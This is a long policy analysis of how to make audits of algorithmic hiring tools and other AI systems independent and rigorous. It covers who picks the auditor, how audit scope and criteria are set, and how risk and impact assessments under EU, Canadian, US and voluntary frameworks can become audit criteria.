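Re-checks are harder to transfer to algorithm audits. In Gujarat, the auditor and the re-checker used the same equipment and standard procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Some parts of an algorithm audit are as easy to repeat, or easier. Two people who apply the same written formula to the same saved records should get the same impact ratio, whereas chimney smoke varies from day to day. But there is no instrument for deciding whether a recruiter relies too heavily on a score. Even for technical tests, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*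 (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure.

A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker should therefore apply only to figures calculated by a method set by law. If it also covered matters of judgement, auditors would earn more by guessing the conventional answer than by reporting an unusual problem. For matters of judgement, a reviewer could check whether the auditor did the interviews she described and whether her evidence supports her conclusion.

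A pollution auditor could finish a visit in a day, but an auditor new to the screening tool might need weeks to understand its data and software. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A non-renewable three-year term would spread that cost, and the auditor would still have nothing to gain from pleasing the developer.

Gujarat also had more auditors volunteer for the scheme than it could use, and 42 firms were working in the two regions in the first year. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team. That standard may be too strict for a screening tool, but a random draw from a short list could still send a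 credit-scoring specialist to audit software that reads résumés. The regulator would have to draw only from auditors who are qualified for the type of system and have no conflict of interest.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. The central pool held money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into such a pool or challenge it in court.

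### Who commissions the audit

Legislators can let the audited organization choose its auditor, give that choice to a regulator, have a public body do the audit, or rely on someone else who bears the risk.

| Arrangement | Cost | Supply of skilled auditors | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee chooses and pays | Lowest to administer; competition pushes fees down | Firms enter wherever there is demand, whether or not they are skilled | Lenient auditors win business, and cheap ones skip the work |
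| Auditee pays into a pool and a regulator assigns | Full fee plus administration and re-checks | Needs a list long enough for a real draw | Fees set too low, poor matches, or collusion over time |
| Regulator or public audit office does the work | Falls on taxpayers or a levy | Public salaries compete with those of AI companies | Backlogs, thin inspections and political pressure |
| Insurer or customer commissions it | Falls on the buyer, or on premiums | Large buyers can hire specialists; small ones can't | Examines the buyer's losses and neglects harm to applicants |

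Defenders of letting the auditee choose its auditor usually argue that auditors will be careful to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) points out that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. But that threat did not stop Andersen from approving them. Reputation probably works best when a few large firms have a lot to lose and outsiders eventually discover the truth, as investors do when a company goes bankrupt. Outsiders may not discover errors in automated decisions, since a rejected applicant may never find out that the screening tool misread her qualifications.

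With a pool, re-checks need not cost much. If an audit of the screening tool costs $60,000, a re-check costs $30,000, and the regulator re-checks one audit in five, each developer pays an extra $6,000, or 10%. Setting the fee is difficult. Too low a fee would recreate the Gujarat market, in which auditors couldn't afford to do the work. Where there are too few auditors for a draw, the regulator could approve the developer's choice and still re-check a sample. This would catch careless work, but the auditor would still be hoping for another contract from the developer.

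Public bodies don't need the auditee's business, which makes them attractive auditors of systems that police forces or benefits offices use. But public inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because the state pollution board's own inspections seemed not to enforce the law. The board was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and a regulator overseeing every hiring tool in a country could face a similar load. A public audit office also needs protection from the government whose systems it examines, such as a budget that the responsible minister can't cut.

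Customers and insurers want to know about risks that could cost them money. Credit ratings offer some evidence that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared a rating agency paid by investors with one paid by bond issuers. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But the hospital group, as a customer, is a weaker check than a bond investor, because the rejected applicant bears most of the harm from a bad score. If 300 employers use the same tool, each also has a reason to wait for another to pay for the audit. An insurer avoids that problem, but it will focus on its own potential payouts, which may be very small if few applicants can prove discrimination.

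A legislator who wants comparable audits of many similar hiring tools should probably choose a pool with re-checks. Public audit suits a small number of government systems with serious consequences. An audit commissioned by a customer helps in deciding whether to buy, but it is a poor substitute for one that protects applicants.

### Rotation, cooling-off and shopping

Mandatory rotation limits auditors' familiarity with the company, and the case for it is stronger when they work inside the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo told Krywko that embedded evaluators get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise staff who have become almost their friends.

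Rotation does much less to stop auditors from being lenient in the hope of future income. Gujarat's plants had to change audit firms after three years, and false reporting was still common. A plant could replace one lenient firm with another, and the first firm could find new clients who also wanted leniency. Rotation works better when a regulator chooses the successor. Frequent rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a complicated system. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation before the 2002 reforms, but Congress did not adopt it.

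Each additional year of a cooling-off period, before or after an audit, also removes some experienced people from the market. A country with five competent auditors of hiring tools might manage a one-year wait but not a three-year one. A regulator can lengthen the period as the market grows.

Neither measure stops a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. The developer could describe its tool to four firms and hire the one that sounds most relaxed. It could also dismiss an auditor when bad results start to appear and begin again with another. In 2008 New York's attorney general made credit rating agencies agree to require payment for their ratings in advance, so that an agency would have less to lose by giving a poor one. An audit law can go further:

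The developer must register each audit with the regulator and pay the full fee before work begins. The developer may not end the audit without the regulator's consent. If an audit stops early, the auditor must tell the regulator why and hand over any findings.

With this clause, an abandoned audit leaves a record. It doesn't prevent the informal conversations beforehand, which only assignment by someone else can do.

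### Licensing and the new state laws

A licence can require training, impose a code of conduct and allow a regulator to punish auditors. Licensing also produces the list of auditors needed for a pool. But auditors in Gujarat were already qualified and certified, and could lose their certificates for false reports. They had little reason to fear this penalty because the board reviewed most reports only as a formality. A licensing body should therefore re-check finished audits and be willing to revoke licences.

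California went furthest in 2026. Its AB 1405, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), creates a state registry of AI auditors. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts testified for the California measures. A companion law, SB 813, directs a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside assessors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" and sees the California laws as preparation for future audit requirements (MLex, 2026).

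The 2025 version of the bill, the California Assembly's *AB 1405* (2025), defined an AI auditor as someone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party," and a "covered audit" as one that a state statute required an independent third-party auditor to perform. Under that wording, a journalist who tested the screening tool on her own initiative would not have been an AI auditor. A drafter who bans unregistered audits should keep a limit of this kind, or the ban could silence the outsiders most likely to expose a weak official audit. The March 2026 text also banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of auditor misconduct, according to the summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2026).

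Virginia has only begun to consider licences. Its HB 797 tells a legislative commission to study the matter and recommend a law.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. California and New York had imposed safety duties on such developers without requiring such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. Like New York City's bar on financial interests, this rule probably doesn't exclude an auditor who hopes to be rehired the next year.

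The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) would not cover the hospital group's tool, because the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and a screening tool harms applicants one at a time. Congress may add federal rules. A June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a subtitle on independent verification.

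### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the two-page document commits them to four layers of oversight for their frontier models:

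- internal controls on what the models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

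In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That wording omits "independent", although the accord itself still requires the auditor to be independent. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

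Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends. Her description of the gap is still accurate, because a company could hire a firm that helped design its controls and call the audit independent.

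An auditor at A-LIGN, another firm that sells audits to technology companies, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut. A-LIGN has a commercial interest in such rules too, but prices in Gujarat support the argument. Plants there could buy a report for little more than half the cost of a proper audit, so an honest firm that charged the full cost would have struggled to compete.

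The six companies could improve on the accord without waiting for a law by letting their independent board committees choose the auditors. The managers responsible for the safety controls would then not choose who audits those controls. The timetable makes this difficult because the companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December but aim to have the committees meet to review compliance by 31 January, so managers may have signed the contracts before the committees meet.

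## Setting the scope and the criteria

An independent auditor can still give a developer's screening tool a clean report if the audit leaves out the part that fails. The audit's scope (the systems, versions, uses, places and period it covers) and criteria therefore need as much care as the choice of auditor. Someone must first decide whether the system needs an audit, and in New York City the employer makes that decision.

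### Who decides that a system is covered

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to software whose scores or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. A computer must also have determined, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. A points system whose weights the hospital group's staff chose by hand would therefore fall outside the law.

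If the hospital group hired in New York, it could say that its recruiter gives experience more weight than the score and is free to open the folder of low-scoring applications. The woman who scored 57 could answer that nobody read her application, so the score alone decided it. Whether the law applies depends on which account is right, and the hospital group makes that judgment first. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties.

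In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers comply. They drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

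These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. An employer might still be looking for an auditor or have paid for an audit and kept it private. The students could also have missed a report on an obscure page, and they could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders find no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. These replies are too few to represent the whole sample, but they suggest that employers make full use of their discretion.

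Public bodies in the Netherlands have similar discretion. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The court concluded that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

A drafter can reduce this discretion by defining coverage according to a system's effect on the applicant. For example, a law could cover any system whose output can change the decision or determine whether a person reads the application. It could also require an employer that considers its tool exempt to file a signed explanation with the regulator. An employer without an audit would then either have a recorded exemption that someone can challenge or be in breach of the law.

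### How narrow choices produce clean reports

Once a system is covered, the scope should name the exact version of the software, its settings and the cut-off. Suppose that in March the developer replaces the part of the tool that reads qualifications. An audit published in April could truthfully report few errors because it tested the February version. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed 116 audits published under Local Law 144 up to November 2024. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one year's audit and the next.

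The next choice is which uses and places to cover. New York lets employers that use the same tool pool their records for a single audit if each contributes any records it has. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the hospital group, and 40 men and 28 women pass, so women pass at 70% of the men's rate. At the other employers in the pool, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 200 of each pass. In the pooled figures, women pass at 95% of the men's rate, and the hospital group can post that result on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained, and they couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

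Some audits did not examine any real use of the tool. New York allows "test data" when an employer has too few records for a statistically significant result. In at least one audit, according to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so such an audit is very likely to find little bias whatever the tool does.

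A description of the use should also name the population. Dutch probation services use a tool called OxRec to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. NL Times (2026) reports that inspectors criticised it for relying on older Swedish data that does not reflect today's Dutch offenders. Its developer, Fazel, replied that the model had been revised for the Dutch prison and probation population and that a peer-reviewed journal had published the results. An audit could support either side, depending on whether its scope specified Dutch offenders at the time of the revision or Dutch offenders today. If the tool is in current use, the scope should specify today's offenders.

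The period matters because employers change how they use a tool. If the hospital group raises its cut-off to 70 every January to cope with a flood of applications, an audit of April to December will miss the months when the cut-off is strictest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that Local Law 144 lets employers leave out periods as long as they disclose the choice. Gerchick and colleagues compared 2024 audits with their 2023 predecessors and found that some appeared to reuse data from the same period. The European Commission's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act are stricter. Each audit must cover the period that starts immediately after the last one ended, and any sample must represent the whole period, including changes to the service. The report must also record any breach that lasted for only part of the period.

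The scope must then specify which layers the auditor will examine: data, performance, contextual suitability or all three. Local Law 144 requires only a comparison of outcomes between groups, which concerns performance. An auditor can complete this comparison without asking where the 40,000 old applications came from or whether the recruiter ever opens the folder.

The choice of harms and groups can narrow an audit further. New York City requires comparisons by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 55 can still do well on all of them. The city also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In one of the city's worked examples, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only one of 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity to fall below the common four-fifths threshold, with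 a ratio of 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so an auditor could leave that ratio out.

The exclusion has a good statistical reason, since one decision can change a small group's ratio considerably. Had the employer selected eight of those 17 women instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor must still report the number of applicants and the selection rate for an excluded group, so a determined reader can work out the ratio. But in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, auditors had left out 20% of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of records would often be better than leaving a small group out every year.

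Criteria can be weak because they measure the wrong thing or because they set no minimum. For tools that score applicants, New York compares the shares of each group that score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at the hospital group, the median score is 48, and half of each sex scores above it. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if 300 men and 180 women reach the cut-off of 60, women pass at 60% of the men's rate. The law also sets no minimum ratio. Another of the city's worked examples, for a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33, and an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool.

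The last choice is materiality, which is how large an error must be before it changes the auditor's conclusion. Suppose the auditor treats any fault that affects fewer than 5% of applications as immaterial. Of 10,000 applications, 500 list foreign qualifications, and the tool misreads 300 of those. The fault affects 60% of the people with foreign qualifications but only 3% of all applications, so it doesn't change the auditor's conclusion. The Commission's rules require the auditor to set a materiality threshold before the work begins and to describe it in the report. Under these rules, errors count "individually or aggregated", so a platform can fail because of many small faults. A hiring law should also apply the threshold to each affected group separately.

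### Ways of dividing the subject

An auditor who wants to avoid such gaps can start from a published framework, such as *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The framework has four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Governance covers the processes for managing and overseeing a system, and monitoring covers whether it stays reliable and relevant over time.

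Mökander and colleagues proposed a different division for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model, a model audit tests the model before release, and an application audit examines a product built on it. This suits systems with a long supply chain because auditors can examine the developer separately from the companies that build products on its model. A hospital group that bought a screening tool built on another company's language model would need the application audit most, because the other two don't examine how the tool is used on ward clerks.

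The Netherlands Court of Audit audits the Dutch government. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) sets out the five headings the court uses: governance, model and data, privacy, IT controls (such as passwords and access logs), and ethics.

| Framework | Data | Performance | Contextual suitability | Outside the three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Data | Performance; monitoring | Part of performance (fit with the programme's objectives); part of monitoring | Governance |
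| Mökander and colleagues | Part of the model audit | Model audit | Application audit | Governance audit |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Model and data; privacy | Model and data | Part of ethics | Governance; IT controls |

The GAO and Dutch frameworks match only loosely. GAO defines its data principle by quality, reliability and representativeness, so an auditor who read only that definition could overlook whether the developer had a right to the data. An auditor using the Dutch framework is more likely to catch this because privacy has its own heading. But that framework puts the model and its data under one heading, so an auditor could test the model thoroughly and say little about the data.

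All three frameworks include governance, which the layers of data, performance and context don't fully cover. Suppose a manager leaves the hospital group but her login still works, and somebody uses it to raise the cut-off to 70. An auditor who tests the tool at 60 could find nothing wrong in any layer. The scope should therefore have a fourth heading, control, that covers who is responsible for the system, who can change it and who would notice a change. The Dutch court's results show how much an audit can find under this heading.

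### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied its framework to algorithms that government bodies were using. Some only supported staff, for instance by finding the right address for a traffic fine. Others made decisions partly automatically, such as whether to award housing benefit. According to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, the framework covers simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning, so it would also cover a points system with weights chosen by hand.

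Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. As the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) explains, they assess whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and check benefit payments. The other six failed for various reasons:

| User | Purpose | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
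| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessing passport photographs | Outsourced in the same way; could not verify the results or rule out discrimination |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
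| Benefits department of the tax administration | Housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | State pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Auditors who checked only data quality, error rates and fit to context might have missed this.

The court chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and their impact on the public, so the results don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are faulty. It found that the police had not checked their system for discrimination, not that the system discriminates. When a court applies basic requirements to nine different systems, it is much easier to establish that a check is missing than to measure discrimination in each system. A report should make clear which kind of finding it contains. Although the requirements were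 basic, the court set them itself after consulting many government organisations, and the audited bodies could not choose easier ones.

### Whose yardstick

Platforms have more influence over the criteria under the Digital Services Act. Before the audit begins, a platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Under the European Commission's rules, the auditor must then define the audit criteria based on this information. If the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor has doubts about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

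Under this approach, the screening tool could pass its audit even though it fails for most people with foreign qualifications. Suppose the developer's benchmark is to read qualifications correctly in 95% of applications. The tool misread 300 applications out of 10,000, so it achieves 97% and passes. A fully independent auditor who saw the problem might still have to report it in a comment.

The Commission had some reason to start from the platforms' benchmarks, because the Act's duties are broad and new, and when the rules came out there were no agreed measures of, for example, adequate protection of minors. The rules also give auditors some discretion, because auditors must judge whether a platform's measures against risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". That partly answers the German Marshall Fund's objection that auditors need only check whether a platform assessed its risks.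 An auditor could use this wording to reject a weak benchmark, but would have to be willing to argue with a client over an ambiguous rule.

For a hiring tool, the legislator or a standards body should set the minimum criteria, and the auditor should be free to add stricter ones. The auditor can draw on the auditee's benchmarks and impact assessment when choosing what to test. If the auditor thinks a benchmark is too low to meet the legal duty, the rules should require the auditor to issue a negative conclusion.

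### A standard that five weak audits could meet

Criteria written by an outside body can also fail, as a standard for DNA analysis shows. American forensic laboratories often use software to interpret crime-scene samples that contain DNA from several people. The software produces a likelihood ratio, a number that expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a particular person's DNA is in the sample. Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it and establish which kinds of sample it works for. ASB 018, a standard that the American Academy of Forensic Sciences Standards Board published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Some judges treat compliance with it as a reason to admit the evidence.

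In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin and colleagues examined five test reports by four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. They treated these tests as audits, although the laboratories were checking software they wanted to use themselves, and the developer seems to have done some of the work. They listed every requirement in the standard ASB 018 that contains the word "shall", read each as permissively as possible, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. All five reports met the requirements on this reading but fell short of the aims stated or implied in the standard and its factsheet.

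The first problem was the scope of the tests. An analyst has to enter how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can make the software's result wrong. Two laboratories tested the software with the true number, which an analyst working on a real case doesn't know. New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates in a 2021 test, and they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of the software's errors resulted from those estimates.

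The reports were also vague about what counted as good enough. In Maryland's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate reached 16%. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it hadn't stated beforehand what it expected. To check whether repeated runs gave similar results, Maryland's laboratory used one four-person sample, while New York's used eight samples with two to five contributors. ASB 018 requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. None of the reports called an error unacceptable or used the errors to rule out any type of sample, although the main purpose of the tests was to find such limits.

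Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording of the standard. It defines the system as software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and, separately, to evaluate what users enter, so a laboratory can do both without measuring how users' mistakes affect accuracy. Test samples should represent the laboratory's intended casework, but the standard does not require the laboratory to write down what that casework is.

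The study can't show how most laboratories behave, because the public repository held only five reports, while STRmix's creators say that 91 American laboratories use it. Three of the five reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance. A strict assessor might also have failed some of them. But the early reports strengthen the criticism of the standard in one respect, because laboratories could apparently meet it without changing their existing practice.

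### From "address" to a test

Jin and colleagues quote a rule from Lam and colleagues that criteria must let auditors "form an unambiguous opinion" about whether the auditee meets them. A typical requirement for the screening tool might fail that test:

> The developer shall address the accuracy of the tool for applicants with foreign qualifications.

The developer could comply by holding a meeting. A testable version says who must do what, how much is enough and what happens if the tool fails:

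> Before the audit, the developer must list the countries whose qualifications the tool is meant to read. The auditor must draw a random sample of 200 applications from the past 12 months for each listed country, or take all of them if there are fewer. Two recruiters who cannot see the tool's output must record the qualifications in each application and settle any differences. The tool passes for a country if it agrees with the recruiters on at least 95% of that country's applications. The deployer may not use the score to reject applicants with qualifications from an unlisted country or one for which the tool fails.

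The list of countries states the intended use, a step ASB 018 left out. Without it, nobody can check whether a sample represents that use. Reporting results separately for each country prevents a good average from hiding a bad result for a small group. Under the last sentence, a failure restricts how the system may be used, and the developer no longer has an incentive to list only the easy countries.

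The 95% threshold is a judgement, and a drafter should expect the developer to argue for a lower one. Sample size also affects which tools pass. A tool that reads exactly 95% of a country's qualifications correctly could easily score 92% or 98% on a sample of 200, so it would fail about as often as it passed. The drafter has to decide in advance who bears the risk of this sampling error. The clause above puts much of it on the developer, which can protect itself by building a tool that comfortably exceeds 95%. Failing a tool only when the auditor is confident that its true accuracy is below 95% would put more of the risk on applicants.

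## Turning risk and impact assessments into audit criteria

The hospital group can draw some of the audit criteria for its screening tool from the risk or impact assessments it probably completed before it started using the tool. These forms contain many statements about what the software does and how staff will use it, which might include "a human reviews every decision". An auditor can turn such a statement into a requirement and test it.

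The completed form records only what the hospital group expects and promises. The person who wrote in March that a human reviews every decision may have meant it, but did not yet know how many applications would arrive in January. An audit tests whether the record is true and whether it is complete, because an organisation can answer every question honestly and still leave out an important fault that the form does not cover.

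### Two European assessments

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must write a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Scoring job applicants normally qualifies. The organisation writes the assessment itself, with advice from its data protection officer if it has one, and where appropriate asks the people affected for their views. It must consult the regulator before going ahead only if it concludes that a high risk remains despite its safeguards.

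In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted a draft common form. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) gives an auditor several starting points. It has spaces for what the organisation left out of the assessment and why, for quality thresholds for each item of personal data, and for a discussion of how effective each safeguard is. It also separates harms that the system could cause when it works as designed from harms that follow from malfunctions or leaks. But each safeguard can be marked "planned", "partially implemented" or "implemented", so an organisation can truthfully complete the form when most of its safeguards don't exist yet.

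The EDPB took comments until 9 June and planned to finalise the template afterwards, so that national authorities could adopt it or make their own forms compatible with it. The GDPR may also change, as proposed amendments were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) in August.

The EU's AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which a deployer must complete before it first uses certain high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of Article 27. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms those people face. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harms occur, including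 how it will handle complaints.

This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The hospital group would probably have to do the assessment because it provides health care, but a supermarket that used the same tool to hire cashiers would not.

The deployer sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority or anyone else to approve it. The list doesn't cover the tool's error rate or the origin of its training data, although the deployer has to take account of what the developer discloses. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the developer has already done. The hospital group could therefore adopt an assessment that the developer wrote before anyone chose 60 as the cut-off.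 It would have to update the assessment if it judged for itself that something on the list had changed.

Since July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has allowed deployers to fill in parts of this assessment by copying from the data protection assessment or referring to it. This saves work, but a statement that appears in both assessments is still only one piece of evidence for an auditor. The regulation also requires the European Commission's AI Office to develop a template. Article 27 will apply to hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Deployers who want to start earlier can use ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which two human rights organisations wrote mainly for public authorities.

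### Canada and California

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The questionnaire covers the system's purpose, design and data, the decision it affects, and the department's measures to reduce risk. The resulting score places the system at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels.

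The department has to publish the results. From level II upwards it must also obtain a peer review from a qualified expert, who may work for a government body, a university, a non-profit organisation or a contractor. It then publishes the review or a summary. Neither European assessment requires such a reviewer. But the review takes place before launch, so it can't show whether staff later use the system as the department described.

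California's rules on risk assessments took effect on 1 January 2026. They cover, among other things, larger businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The business must describe the system's data and logic, including the logic's limits, and weigh the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. Businesses that were already using such technology have until the end of 2027 to do this.

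From 2028, an executive must attest to the state privacy agency that the business carried out its assessments, and the agency can demand the full reports. The executive does not have to attest that every answer in them is correct, which would be much harder to guarantee.

### Three voluntary frameworks

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, take part in regular assessments. The framework contains no pass marks, so an organisation can follow it and still decide how much error to accept. In 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework, so a contract that relies on it should name the version.

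HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council adopted it in November 2024. An organisation using it analyses the context of use, consults the people affected, rates the possible harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and plans how to reduce them. HUDERIA makes consultation a separate stage, whereas the GDPR requires it only where appropriate.

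ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is a guide to conducting and documenting an AI impact assessment. It covers data, the model, the setting in which people will use the system, and foreseeable misuse. It contains only recommendations, so a certification body can't certify an organisation against it. Organisations can still use it to prepare the impact assessment required by ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for AI management systems.

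### Bank models and "effective challenge"

American banks have long separated the people who check a model from the people who build it. In April 2026 three bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

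These experts validate a model by examining whether its design and assumptions are sound, comparing its outputs with what happened later, and monitoring it as conditions change. The guidance also covers models that a bank buys, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. By the same logic, the hospital group would compare the scores of the ward clerks it hired with how they later performed, rather than simply accept the developer's figures.

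The structure is worth borrowing, but the 2026 guidance is a weak source of criteria. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a lending model that wrongly refuses a small group of customers at little cost to the bank could count as low-risk. It also excludes generative AI, agentic AI and simple rule-based systems.

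The guidance also makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is sensible for a bank with few specialists, but it weakens an outsider's objection to a validator who reports to the head of development. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank regulator's bulletin announcing the change, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including the kinds the new guidance does not cover.

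| Instrument | Who completes it | Who reviews it | Layers it mainly covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment (EU) | Organisation that decides how to use the data | Data protection officer advises; regulator only if high risk remains | Data; some context | Binding; common template issued in draft |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (EU) | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Authority receives it but need not approve it | Context | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
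| Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Canada) | Federal department | Peer reviewer, from level II | Data and context; some performance | Binding on federal departments |
| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST) | Any organisation that chooses to | Internal or independent assessors | All three, without pass marks | Voluntary |
| HUDERIA (Council of Europe) | Public or private bodies that choose to | No fixed reviewer; affected people take part | Context | Voluntary |
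| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Organisation's own approver | All three, as guidance | Voluntary |
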